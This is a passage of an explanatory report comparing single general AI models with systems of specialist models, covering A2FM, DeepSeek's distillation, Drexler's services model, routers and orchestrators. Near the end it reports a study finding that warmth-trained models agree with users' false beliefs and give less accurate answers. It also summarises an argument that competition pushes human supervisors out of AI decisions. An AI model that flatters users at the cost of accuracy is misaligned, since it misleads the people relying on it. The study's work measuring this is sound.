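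The transfer argument combines two claims that need different evidence. The first, that many tasks call for all three skills, is fairly clear, but a team of specialised models could also supply all three. Only the second, that training a network in one skill improves it at another, gives a reason to put all three in one set of weights. To test the second claim, a developer would have to train copies of one base model with and without the reasoning stage and compare how well they use tools. Comparing successive commercial models can't isolate the effect because they differ in too many other ways.

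A single model has another advantage that doesn't depend on transfer. Before a chatbot answers, it may have to do several small jobs, such as deciding whether to search the web and writing the search query. Companies usually give these jobs to a separate small model, as Belcak and colleagues at NVIDIA recommend for agents. But the small model has to process the whole conversation again because it can't reuse the main model's stored computations. DeepSeek instead adds a special marker for each job to the main model's input, so the main model can do the job without repeating that processing, and can do some of the jobs in parallel. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this significantly shortens the wait for the first word of a reply and removes the need to maintain a second model. The estimate that small models are 10 to 30 times cheaper to run leaves out this repeated processing.

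### Three modes in one network

*A2FM* (2025), from a team at the phone maker OPPO, describes a fairly small model, with 32 billion weights, that has three modes: instant, reasoning and agentic (tool use). The team attributed the split between reasoning and tool-using models to their different training objectives, and noted that both kinds waste effort on simple questions.

For each request *x*, the network writes a label naming a mode *m* and then answers in that mode. Write π_route(*m* | *x*) for the probability that it picks mode *m*. In that mode it produces a trajectory τ_*m*, which may be a direct answer, a chain of thought or a record of tool calls, and a function *f_m* extracts the final answer from it. The expected quality of the mode on this request is

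Q_*m*(*x*) = E[Acc(*x*, *f_m*(*x*, τ_*m*))]

where Acc is a score between 0 and 1 for accuracy, and E stands for the average over the trajectories that the mode might produce. The aim of training is to make the following as large as possible:

E_*x*∼*D* [ Σ_*m* π_route(*m* | *x*) × Q_*m*(*x*) ]

Here *D* is the mixture of requests the model receives, *x*∼*D* means the average is over requests drawn from *D*, and Σ sums over the three modes. Training can raise the total by improving the choice of mode or the answers within a mode, and it does both in the same weights.

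Suppose the chance of a correct plan for the Lisbon trip is 0.1 in instant mode, 0.3 in reasoning mode and 0.8 with tools. A network that picks these modes with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 has an expected accuracy of 0.01 + 0.06 + 0.56 = 0.63. It could reach 0.8 by always using tools for this request. If someone asks for the capital of Portugal, all three modes may be certain to succeed, and then the quick answer scores no higher than the others. The formula has no term for the resources each mode uses, so the team had to add one during training.

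The team began with supervised fine-tuning, training an existing conversational model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on about 11,000 trajectories: 5,289 agentic, 2,829 reasoning and 2,890 instant. Each trajectory began with a label for its mode. When more than one mode seemed suitable, the team chose the one that had been most accurate on that question. It also excluded text returned by tools from the training, so that the model would learn to write good tool calls rather than memorise search results.

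The team then used reinforcement learning on 6,000 questions, with 12 attempts at each. Left to itself, a network might settle on a favourite mode early and never discover that another works better. The team therefore forced three attempts in each mode, by writing the label into the start of the response, and let the network choose freely in the remaining three. The reward for an attempt is a product:

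reward = accuracy × adaptive reward × format

Accuracy is 1 if a judge model accepts the answer and 0 otherwise, and format is 1 if the response follows the rules of its mode. The adaptive reward contains the penalty for cost. If instant mode succeeds often enough on a question, the team classes the question as easy, and any other mode then earns only

1 − *p*^α

where *p* is the share of the nine forced attempts that succeeded and α, which the team set to 2, controls the strength of the penalty. If eight of the nine succeeded, *p* is about 0.89, and a correct answer that used reasoning or tools earns about 0.21, while a correct instant answer earns 1. If all nine succeeded, the slower answer earns nothing, exactly like a wrong one. Hard questions carry no penalty. The algorithm then compares the 12 attempts with one another, much as DeepSeek did for R1.

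The model scored 70.4% on AIME25, the 2025 edition of the high-school mathematics exam, and 13.4% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Its AIME25 score was lower than o1's 79.2% but higher than those of several models of the period trained to reason with code. On BrowseComp it beat three of the four specialised search models in the comparison. GPT-4.1, a better-known general model, scored 37.0% and 1.5% respectively. These are all 2025 scores, and newer models score far higher, but they show that a single network could match or beat narrower models of its time.

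Both results come from runs in which the model chose its own mode. The paper's opening chart, by contrast, ranks A2FM first in average score on tool-use and general tests and second on reasoning, and for this chart the team used whichever mode suited each test best. The difference matters because real requests don't arrive with the best mode already marked. Forcing the right mode helped on some tests and made no difference, or did harm, on others:

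| Test | Model chooses its mode (%) | One forced mode (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (mathematics) | 70.4 | 70.4 (reasoning) |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 13.4 | 14.4 (agentic) |
| GAIA (tasks for assistants) | 57.3 | 60.7 (agentic) |
| XBench-DeepSearch (web search) | 56.0 | 54.0 (agentic) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 16.7 | 20.6 (agentic) |

Letting the model choose its own mode cut the cost of each correct answer on general-knowledge questions to $0.00487, which is 45.2% less than in reasoning mode and 33.5% less than in agentic mode. On SuperGPQA, where human experts rated the difficulty of the questions, the model answered 61.1% of the easy ones instantly and only 5.3% of the difficult ones. Its accuracy averaged 53.8% across all the tests except the AIME, compared with 55.4% for the best mode on each test. Some of its mistakes on BrowseComp came from relying on what it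 had memorised when it should have searched.

A2FM is good evidence that reasoning and tool use fit into one network of moderate size. It doesn't show that combining them improves either one, because the comparison did not include separate 32-billion-weight models, one for each mode, trained on the same examples. It also leaves out conversation. The instant mode learned from the simpler questions in the search and reasoning data, and its score depends on correct answers, so neither the training nor the testing measured whether people liked talking to the model.

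### Specialists that become one model

OPPO's single model was also trained on examples from two others, both made by DeepSeek. R1 produced the reasoning examples, and V3.1, a more general model, produced the rest. The team chose each for its strength in the mode its examples would teach, so the unified model depended on others having already built a strong reasoning model.

DeepSeek has used the same technique on its own models since 2024. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company distilled the habits of checking and reflecting from an R1-series model into V3, its ordinary conversational model. V3 became notably better at reasoning, and DeepSeek kept control of the length and style of its answers. Developers have since made this a regular stage of training. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) reports that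 the makers of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni trained experts in separate domains and then distilled them into one generalist. Zhipu AI made GLM-4.5 the same way, from three experts.

DeepSeek trained V4 using a similar procedure to V3.2's, except for one stage. It first trained a specialist for each domain, such as mathematics or programming, by fine-tuning a model and then applying reinforcement learning with prompts and rewards from that domain. It also trained separate specialists for different amounts of thinking, by varying the penalty for long answers and the amount of text the model could use. DeepSeek then replaced V3.2's next stage, reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, entirely with on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates its own responses and is trained to match the specialists' predictions for each token.

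More than ten teachers took part. If π_θ is the student, with weights θ, and π_*Ei* is expert number *i* out of *N*, training reduces the quantity

L(θ) = Σ *w_i* × D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_*Ei*)

where the sum runs over the *N* experts and *w_i* is the importance given to each. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from the expert's. For every possible token, it multiplies the student's probability by the logarithm of the ratio between the student's probability and the expert's, and adds up the results. It is zero only when the two agree completely.

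Suppose that only two tokens are possible at some point in a proof. The expert gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the student moves to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to about 0.04. Because the student wrote the text up to this point, the training also shows it how to continue after its own mistakes, which copying the expert's finished solutions would not do. DeepSeek designed the method so that the student learns mainly from the expert relevant to the task, such as the mathematics expert on a mathematics problem.

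The resulting model offers three settings: no thinking, long thinking and the longest possible thinking. They are modes of one model, but they began as separately trained specialists.

People on both sides can use this procedure as evidence. In favour of division, *DeepSeek-V4* says specialists are trained separately because merging them by distillation avoids the loss of performance that developers often see when they average the weights of several models or train one model on mixed tasks. This loss is the negative transfer that Goldfeder and colleagues describe, and DeepSeek redesigned its training to avoid it.

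Goldfeder and colleagues expected interference between skills to keep specialists ahead of a combined system, but DeepSeek distilled ten kinds of expertise into one network. The difficulty seems to lie largely in learning the skills together, and less in storing them, since distillation could not have put them in a network that had no room for them. DeepSeek had already paid to train the specialists and could have released them at little extra training cost, but it merged them into a general model, which it made in two sizes. The technical obstacle that Karpathy described had not stopped DeepSeek from making specialists, so it merged them for some other reason, probably because one model is more convenient to run and sell.

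Merging specialists into one model leaves some traces of their separate training. A specialist trained only on questions and final answers can reach the same answer by many lines of reasoning, and its training favours some of them. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* points out that the final model inherits these preferences, although nobody chose them. A general model may therefore reason in one style about mathematics and in another about law, because it learned the two from different specialists.

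On balance, the procedure supports the view that people will use one general model, while developers will train separate types. That arrangement is stable only while the merged model performs nearly as well as its teachers. If it were much worse at programming than the programming specialist, customers would have a reason to pay for the specialist, and a developer who had already trained one could start selling it quickly.

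## The view that different models will work together behind one interface

DeepSeek trained more than ten specialists and merged them into one model. A developer could instead keep the specialists separate and connect them with software, so that the user still types into a single box. People who favour this arrangement focus on building and judging the whole system of models. If they are right, the field need not settle on either one general model or a set of separate products, because one system can include both general and specialist models. The user doesn't need to know which model was used.

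### Drexler's services and the case against them

The idea predates ChatGPT. K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, based *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) on what AI systems do, which is provide services by performing tasks. Most studies of very advanced AI at the time imagined a single artificial mind pursuing goals. Drexler expected the range of services to grow until it covered almost anything people want done. Developing a new AI system is also a set of tasks, so AI services can take over that work and build a new service when no existing one meets a need. The collection as a whole then has general intelligence, although no single service has to be general or modify itself. Drexler called this model Comprehensive AI Services.

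Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) illustrates this view with Google Translate. A superhuman version might handle puns across hundreds of languages, but it would still be a translation program that had no plans of its own and couldn't design a rocket. The review also compares AI with older machines. Engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately, whereas evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body.

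Some tasks are harder to assign to a narrow service. Planning a defence against nuclear attack, for example, offers few past cases to learn from, and people approach such problems with common sense drawn from many unrelated subjects. According to the review, Drexler accepts that this work needs a system with broad knowledge that can reason across subjects and learn as it goes, but he counts that system as a service too. This protects his theory by making it less specific. If a broad reasoner is a service, so is a modern general model with a limited assignment. The theory then no longer predicts narrow networks, though it still predicts that people will organise AI as many components with bounded tasks.

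The reviewer showed the piece to several people who disagreed with it, and many of them brought up *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the writer Gwern. In Gwern's sense, a "tool AI" only supplies information for people to act on, while an "agent AI" acts by itself. Gwern expects agents to win for two reasons, one economic and one about intelligence.

Competitors have an economic incentive to remove human supervisors because people slow things down. If a supervisor accounts for half the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the process. Customers also want results more than advice. For example, someone who asks a map program for a route would usually prefer to be driven there.

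Gwern also argues that the ability to choose actions improves a system's thinking. A system learns more efficiently if it can decide which data to examine, how long to work on a problem and when to consult an outside source. An agent can also refrain from acting, so in principle it should do at least as well as a tool on any task.

Leading models now act through tools, as Gwern expected, but neither argument requires the agent to be a single network. A system is an agent in Gwern's sense if it acts without waiting for a person, even if one model assigns the search for fares, another does the search and a third books the flights. The argument about speed does apply to the time such systems spend passing work between models. If this takes up half the time of a task, making the models faster can at most double the speed of the whole task.

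Engineers objected more directly to Drexler. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who thought deep learning had shown that end-to-end training works better than a structured approach. End-to-end training adjusts a whole system according to its final result, with no separately designed parts. Shah thought services would probably arrive before a fully general system, but did not expect them to stay ahead of it.

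The blog Thinking Complete (2019) made the objection more precise by using the post itself as an example. While writing it, the author had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed from conversations and reading, and revised that impression along the way. It is hard to see how separate services for understanding, essay-writing and safety research could have shared that work. The post accepts that an advanced system might consist of modules, but objects to requiring people to specify, or even understand, what each module does and how the modules connect, because a system free to learn its own divisions would do better.

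*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after Drexler's report, points out that he had neglected foundation models, the large general networks that developers adapt to many uses. His report gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task. A reader who commented on the update went further and saw a trend towards one huge system acting as a unified whole. The reader thought GPT-4 was already more unified than Drexler's writing would have suggested.

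The critics have been right so far about the number of base models. One model can now work as a translator, a tutor or a programmer, depending on its instructions. But this also makes systems of models easier to build, because each component can be a general model given a particular task. The remaining dispute is mainly about whether people design the connections between components or the system learns them.

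### Routers and cascades

The simplest system has a fast model, a reasoning model and a router. The router reads each request and sends it to one of the two models, which answers alone. OpenAI put a router in ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in 2025. OPPO's A2FM makes the same decision inside one network by writing the label for a mode, so similar calculations apply whether the choice is between models or between modes.

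Suppose that 80 of 100 requests are easy and 20 are hard. The fast model costs 1 unit per request and gets 95% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right. The reasoning model costs 10 units per request and gets 97% of the easy ones and 85% of the hard ones right. If the fast model handles every request, it gets 76 + 8 = 84 right at a cost of 100 units. If the reasoning model handles every request, it gets 77.6 + 17 = 94.6 right at a cost of 1,000 units.

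A perfect router sends every easy request to the fast model and every hard one to the reasoning model. The models then answer 76 + 17 = 93 requests correctly, at a total cost of 80 + 200 = 280. A more realistic router misroutes 10% of each kind, so it sends 8 easy requests to the reasoning model and 2 hard ones to the fast model.

| Arrangement | Right answers | Total cost | Cost per right answer |
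|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model only | 84 | 100 | 1.19 |
| Reasoning model only | 94.6 | 1,000 | 10.57 |
| Perfect router | 93 | 280 | 3.01 |
| Router wrong 10% of the time | 92.3 | 334 | 3.62 |

Even the imperfect router keeps most of the reasoning model's advantage at a third of the cost. Moving from the fast model to a perfect router gives 9 more right answers for 180 more units, or 20 units each. Sending every question to the reasoning model gives only 1.6 more right answers for another 720 units, or 450 each. Few customers would pay that much for help with holiday plans, though some would for answers to medical questions.

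If the router mistakenly sends an easy request to the reasoning model, it wastes 9 units and makes a right answer slightly more likely. If it mistakenly sends a hard request to the fast model, it saves 9 units but lowers the chance of a right answer from 85% to 40%. A company that cares about accuracy should therefore have its router choose the reasoning model when a request's difficulty is unclear, while a company short of computing power has an incentive to have it choose the fast model. Users can't easily tell which policy is in force.

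A router has to estimate a request's difficulty before any model has tried it. A cascade lets the fast model answer first, checks the answer and passes the request to the reasoning model only if the check fails. With a perfect check, the 16 requests the fast model gets wrong go to the reasoning model, and the total cost is 100 + 160 = 260. If the reasoning model can also answer everything the fast model gets right, the cascade gets 94.6 right, the same number as the reasoning model alone, for about a quarter of the cost.

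Real checks make mistakes too. If the check misses a quarter of the wrong answers and rejects a tenth of the right ones, the cascade gets about 92 right at a cost of 304, much like the imperfect router. These figures leave out the cost of checking and the user's extra wait when both models have to answer. A program can check that a plan for Lisbon comes to less than £900, but it can't easily check whether the two travellers would enjoy it. Cascades therefore suit the checkable problems that reasoning models train on, and are less useful for conversation.

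The calculation supports keeping a cheap model and an expensive one, but they don't have to be a conversational type and a reasoning type. Two sizes of one general model, or one model at two levels of effort, could have the same accuracies and costs. Routing is a reason to have distinct types only if each type is better than the other at some requests, so that choosing well improves the answers as well as lowering the cost.

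### A conversational model in front of a background model

When a router picks the reasoning model, the user has to wait. The wait is tolerable for a written plan, but several minutes of silence would end most spoken conversations. In another design, one model keeps talking to the user while a second model reasons or uses tools in the background.

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by Mira Murati, announced a system of this kind in May 2026. Most voice assistants wait for a small program to detect that the user has stopped speaking, then pass the whole turn to the model. They take in nothing new while they talk. Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* describes a model that alternates between taking in 200 milliseconds of sound, video or text and producing 200 milliseconds of output. It can stay silent in any of these "micro-turns". Because it doesn't have to wait for a turn to end, it can interrupt,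 translate while someone is still speaking, or comment on something it sees.

A model working this way must complete five micro-turns every second, which limits its size. TML-Interaction-Small has 276 billion weights but uses only 12 billion of them for each token, and the company's larger models are still too slow for live use. This would be a reason to use separate models even if talking and reasoning never interfered with each other during training, because reasoning works better without the time limits of live conversation. Faster hardware would relax the limit on the talking model's size, but developers could also use it to let the background model do more reasoning, so a gap between the two might remain.

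When a request needs more than a quick reply, the interaction model hands it to the background model, along with the full conversation. Suppose a user asks aloud for the four-day trip to Lisbon. The interaction model might say that it will look for fares, then ask about hotels while the background model searches. If the user mentions hating early flights, that remark becomes part of the context the two models share. The background model sends back results as it produces them, and the interaction model brings them into the conversation when it suits what the user is doing. Sending the full conversation avoids a common weakness of handoffs, in which the second model receives only a short query and has to infer what the user said earlier.

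The company compared its system with other voice models, including OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 set to reason at length:

| Test | Thinking Machines | GPT-Realtime-2, reasoning at length |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before replying (FD-bench V1) | 0.40 seconds | 1.63 seconds |
| Handling interruptions and background speech (FD-bench V1.5) | 77.8 | 47.8 |
| Following instructions in spoken dialogue (Audio MultiChallenge) | 43.4% | 48.5% |
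| Reasoning about spoken questions (BigBench Audio) | 75.7% alone, 96.5% with the background model | 96.6% |
| Following written instructions (IFEval) | 89.7% | 95.2% |

The system was much better at conversational timing and somewhat worse at following instructions. Thinking Machines also tried tasks that require the model to speak in response to what it sees, such as counting a person's push-ups. The other voice models stayed silent or answered wrongly. They were built to wait for speech, so the result mainly shows that the new design can do something theirs cannot.

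In *Thinking Machines and interaction models*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke was less impressed by the conversational features. He notes that earlier speech models such as Moshi already listened and spoke in tiny alternating slices. He also suspects that adding a strong reasoning model was partly an easy way to improve benchmark scores, although he accepts that any model fast enough for live speech needs some way to hand off hard tasks. He gives the company more credit for the size of the model and for adding video, since facial expressions matter so much in conversation.

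Goedecke's most serious doubt is whether the fast model will know what to hand over and when. This is the routing problem again, except that the weaker model has to make the decision while it is talking. On BigBench Audio, the background model adds about 21 percentage points, so the system would lose roughly ten points if the interaction model failed to pass on half of the questions that needed help. He also wonders whether users will hear the model keep correcting itself as better answers arrive from the background model. A router doesn't have this problem, because only one model speaks. The test scores are little help in measuring the problem, since a benchmark usually counts only the final answer and ignores any awkward retractions before it.

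Outside accounts differ on how closely the two models are linked. *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* (2026), a report from DeepLearning.AI, describes them as jointly trained and contrasts them with Vocal Bridge, a product whose voice model calls a separate reasoning model as a tool. Vocal Bridge can pair any voice model with any reasoning model and needs no training, but its developers must set up the handoffs by hand, and the system still works in turns. Goedecke supposes that any ordinary language model could serve as the background model and that the handoff is probably a tool call. Thinking Machines has not disclosed the background model's design. If Goedecke is right, a customer could easily replace the reasoning model. Joint training would make the two models more like parts of one product than independent types.

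Thinking Machines cites "the bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's argument that general methods overtake hand-built ones as computing power grows, to explain why a model should learn when to speak instead of relying on a separate detector. Shah's objection to Drexler rests on much the same idea, which could also be used against the company's own division between talking and reasoning. So far, the need to answer within a fraction of a second has kept talking and reasoning separate.

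OpenAI's GPT-Live also calls other models for search and harder questions. Yet OpenAI has been merging its reasoning, coding and agentic model lines. It combines skills in one model when the user can wait, and uses several models when the conversation has to keep going.

### Orchestrators trained by reward

An orchestrator makes more decisions than a router or a conversational front. It splits a task, chooses a model for each part, writes the instructions and combines the results. Giving this job to a strong general model and telling it which other models are available can make the system worse, even though it is the obvious approach.

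*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong, tested several models in that role. GPT-5 scored 35.1% on Humanity's Last Exam with web search and code execution. When it could also call other models, its score fell to 21.2% because it gave too much of the work to the weaker GPT-5-mini. Being good at solving problems evidently doesn't make a model good at delegating them. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights that hadn't been trained for the role, by contrast relied heavily on GPT-5, regardless of cost.

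The team, which included Peter Belcak of the small-models paper, then trained Qwen3-8B to delegate. On each turn, the resulting model, Orchestrator-8B, reasons about the current state of the task, makes one call, reads the result and decides what to do next, for up to 50 turns. It calls other models in the same format it uses to call a search engine or a code interpreter. Each of these models comes with a description of its strengths, which a separate model writes after examining how the described model handled ten sample tasks.

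The reward takes account of success, cost, speed and the user's preferences. For an attempt τ,

R(τ) = M(τ) · P if the attempt solves the task, and 0 otherwise

M(τ) is a list of measurements: how often the attempt called each tool, whether it succeeded, what it cost and how long it took. The team rescales each measurement from 0 for the worst attempt in the batch to 1 for the best. Lower cost, shorter time and more calls to a tool each give a higher number. P is a list of weights between 0 and 1 for what the user wants, and the dot means multiplying each measurement by its weight and adding the results. A user worried about privacy, for instance, could give a high weight to searching local files instead of the internet.

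Suppose a user gives success a weight of 1, cost and speed a weight of 0.5 each, and has no favourite tools. One attempt at the Lisbon plan succeeds for 10 cents in 4 minutes, another succeeds for 30 cents in 8 minutes, and a third fails for 2 cents in 1 minute. The first attempt's cost rescales to 0.71 and its time to 0.57, so it earns 1 + 0.5 × 0.71 + 0.5 × 0.57, or about 1.64. The second earns only the 1 for success because it was the slowest and most expensive. The third earns nothing because it failed, even though it was the cheapest and fastest.

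If every attempt in a batch succeeds, only the other terms in the reward distinguish them. An orchestrator can therefore still learn to solve a question it always gets right for less money, whereas DeepSeek's reasoning model learned nothing from such questions. During training, the team varied the prices and the set of available tools so that the model would not just learn to rely on one supplier.

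The following results include scores on FRAMES, which tests reasoning about facts, and τ²-Bench, which tests whether a model calls functions correctly. Cost and time are averages per question over Humanity's Last Exam and FRAMES.

| Model in charge | Can call other models | Humanity's Last Exam (%) | FRAMES (%) | τ²-Bench (%) | Cost (cents) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 | 19.8 |
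| GPT-5 | Yes | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 | 18.3 |
| Orchestrator-8B | Yes | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

The last three rows show that most of the system's accuracy gain came from the strong models it could call, and that training the orchestrator mainly reduced cost. On Humanity's Last Exam, access to other models raised Qwen3-8B's score by about 26 points. Training it to call them added another 6.5 points and cut the cost by two thirds.

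Orchestrator-8B's score on the same exam also fell, to 22.0%, when the researchers gave it a set of models it had not seen in training, which included Claude Opus 4.1 but not GPT-5. It still beat the best untrained orchestrator, which scored 17.8%, so its skill at delegating carried over even without the strength of the original models. The comparison with GPT-5 on τ²-Bench is also less reliable than it looks, because OpenAI had reported 84.2% for GPT-5 but Su and colleagues could reproduce only 77.7%.

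The Tokyo company Sakana AI trained an orchestrator, the Conductor, that plans the whole job in advance (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025, *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*). It was built from a model with 7 billion weights, and its team included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and several open models. For each problem, the Conductor lists the subtasks, the model assigned to each, and the earlier results that each model will receive. In one programming example, it assigns one model to devise an algorithm and another to implement it in Python using the first model's answer. A plan can have up to five steps, and the result of the last step is the answer.

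The Conductor's reward is simpler than NVIDIA's. A plan earns 0 if software cannot read the lists, 0.5 if it is readable but leads to a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer is right. The algorithm then compares several plans for the same problem, just as DeepSeek's algorithm compared several attempts at an answer. If two of four plans lead to right answers, one is readable but leads to a wrong answer, and one is unreadable, their advantages are about +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. The model therefore learns most strongly to avoid unreadable plans.

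The Conductor's plans averaged about three steps, even though its reward did not penalise plans that used more computation. It used fewer steps on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and three or four on harder programming problems. It was trained on 960 problems. Early in training, it gave models sensible subtasks but rarely had one check another's work. By the end, it used planners, asked models to share their reasoning and added steps to check and revise the work.

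This partly answers the objection in *Thinking Complete*. People supplied the format and some examples, but the Conductor learned how to divide a problem and what each model should see. It also writes its plans in ordinary language, so people can read how it has learned to divide problems. However, only the Conductor was trained end-to-end. The other models' weights stayed fixed, so they never learned to work with it or with one another.

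With every model allowed its maximum reasoning budget, the Conductor averaged 77.3% across seven tests, and the best single model, GPT-5, averaged 74.8%. The Conductor led GPT-5 by about one point on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it led GPT-5 by about five points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by less than three. In a more constrained comparison on three tests, the Conductor averaged 61.9%, almost ten points more than the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of an orchestrator's advantage may therefore come from doing extra work on the problem, which a single model can also do if it has the budget.

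The researchers also trained a smaller Conductor with 3 billion weights. It learned to choose the same models in the same proportions, but the larger version scored higher because it wrote better instructions. A router that only chose models would not have gained this advantage. Another version could call itself, read the result of its first plan and write a new one. On BigCodeBench, a programming test where GPT-5 did unexpectedly badly, the revised plans moved work to Claude and Gemini, and the score rose from 37.8% to 40.0%.

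Both projects are stronger evidence for systems of models than for separate types. NVIDIA's set of tools included models specialised in mathematics and code, but it also depended on GPT-5. Sakana's Conductors came to rely on the three most powerful models in their team, all general models from large companies. The clearest specialist in each system is the orchestrator, a small model trained for the narrow job of assigning work to others. The usual division into talking, reasoning and acting does not include this job, which draws on all three.

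Sakana AI has since turned the research into a product. The company's *Sakana Fugu* describes a language model trained to decide when to delegate, how the other models should communicate and how to combine their work. A customer's software calls it as if it were one model. According to the technology site Noqta (2026), a beta version appeared on 25 April 2026 and the full release, in two variants, followed on 22 June. Sakana AI reported that the stronger variant scored 95.1% on GPQA Diamond during the beta, against 94.4% for Gemini 3.1, the best single model in the comparison. The smaller variant scored 92.4%, below both Gemini and Claude Opus 4.6.

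A lead of less than one point on a test that is nearly solved is a weak reason to pay for several models. Sakana AI bases its own case on its finding that orchestration matters most for messy, long-running tasks that a single model call can't easily solve, as quoted in The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos*. Longer tasks give an orchestrator more chances to correct a bad choice, but they also require more handoffs.

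Fugu can also swap one model in its team for another, which Noqta presents as a way to route around export controls. A customer who loses access to one supplier could keep the same interface and software. But Sakana AI needs other companies to sell it strong models, and those companies offer their own agents to the same customers. They could raise their prices, or train a general model to delegate as well as Fugu does.

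## Whether training for one job makes a model worse at another

If training a model for conversation, reasoning or tool use makes it worse at the others, developers have a reason to keep separate specialist models. Otherwise, a single general model is the better investment. Researchers have tested for this effect by training copies of the same model in different ways and comparing their scores.

### How two objectives pull on the same weights

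At each step of training, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the reward. The gradient is the list of these results, one for each weight. The algorithm then moves the weights in the direction of the gradient.

Suppose a network has only two weights. Raising the first by one unit adds 4 points to the network's reasoning score and takes 1 point off its conversation score. Raising the second by one unit adds 1 point to both. The gradients are then

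*g*_reasoning = (4, 1) and *g*_conversation = (−1, 1)

A developer who trains for both jobs at once adds the two gradients, which gives (3, 2), and moves the weights by a tenth of that, or +0.3 and +0.2. Reasoning gains 4 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.4 points. Conversation changes by −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1 points, so it gets slightly worse even though the training included it. Training for conversation alone would have moved the weights by a tenth of the conversation gradient, or −0.1 and +0.1, and conversation would have gained 0.2 points.

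Multiplying the gradients weight by weight and adding the results gives 4 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −3. When the total is negative, a small step that improves the score on one objective at this point in training worsens the score on the other, and when it is positive, the step improves both. If the total is zero, the gradients are at right angles, and a small step for one objective barely changes the other's score.

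Developers can reduce the conflict without separating the models. "Gradient surgery" removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. In the example, the reasoning gradient becomes (2.5, 2.5) and the conversation gradient about (−0.29, 1.18). The same tenth of a step now adds 1.25 points to reasoning and 0.15 to conversation. *MCPDisCo* (October 2026) applies this technique to reasoning and tool use, and also gives the two kinds of token separate rewards. It calls the trade-off a "reasoning-tool seesaw" and attributes it to a failure of joint learning rather than an inherent incompatibility. It also warns that a negative total shows interference only at that point in training, and does not prove that the final scores will move in opposite directions.

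A model can also get worse at one skill after training in another for simpler reasons. The developer may have left the first skill out of the new training, so the network forgot it. Adding back some of the old examples may be enough to restore it. The two behaviours may also conflict, as long deliberation does with a quick reply. This conflict appears even when the weights stay the same, and a model with two modes can handle it. Only interference within the weights is a direct reason to build separate models.

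### Warmth and accuracy

Conversational models learn from human approval, and people often approve of warmth. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested whether making models warmer also makes them less accurate. They collected 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound more empathetic while keeping the content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations, ranging from a model with 8 billion weights to GPT-4o, and asked the original and warm versions the same questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

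The warm versions had higher error rates on all four tests, including increases of 8.6 percentage points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase across all tests was 7.43 points, after allowing for differences between models and tasks. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above this average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and it was 11 points when users added a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France.

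To check whether fine-tuning itself was the cause, the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models also scored nearly as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and school mathematics, although the smallest one lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warmth training apparently left the models able to answer correctly but made them less likely to do so when the user needed comfort or seemed to want agreement.

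Ibrahim and colleagues also instructed two models to be warm without changing their weights. Errors rose again, though the increase was smaller and less consistent. Interference between weights can't explain this result. Agreeing with a mistaken person is often the warmer thing to do, so warmth and accuracy partly conflict. Moving conversation into a separate model would not remove that conflict, and the user would be talking to the less reliable model. The warmth training also rewarded only style. A developer who rewarded both warmth and accuracy might lose much less accuracy, but the experiment did not test this.

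### Reasoning and following instructions

A conversational model also has to follow the user's instructions, including small ones such as a word limit. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared models' direct answers with their answers after step-by-step reasoning. Its main test was IFEval, which has 541 requests with conditions that a program can check, such as "write at least 400 words". Thirteen of the 14 models scored lower when they reasoned first. Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, fell from 75.2% to 59.0%.

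The researchers read through the answers to find out why. Reasoning helped with fiddly requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when a model planned the content so thoroughly that it did not keep to a simple limit, or when it added a comment meant to be helpful that broke a rule. For example, a model told to write only in a foreign language might add an explanation in English.

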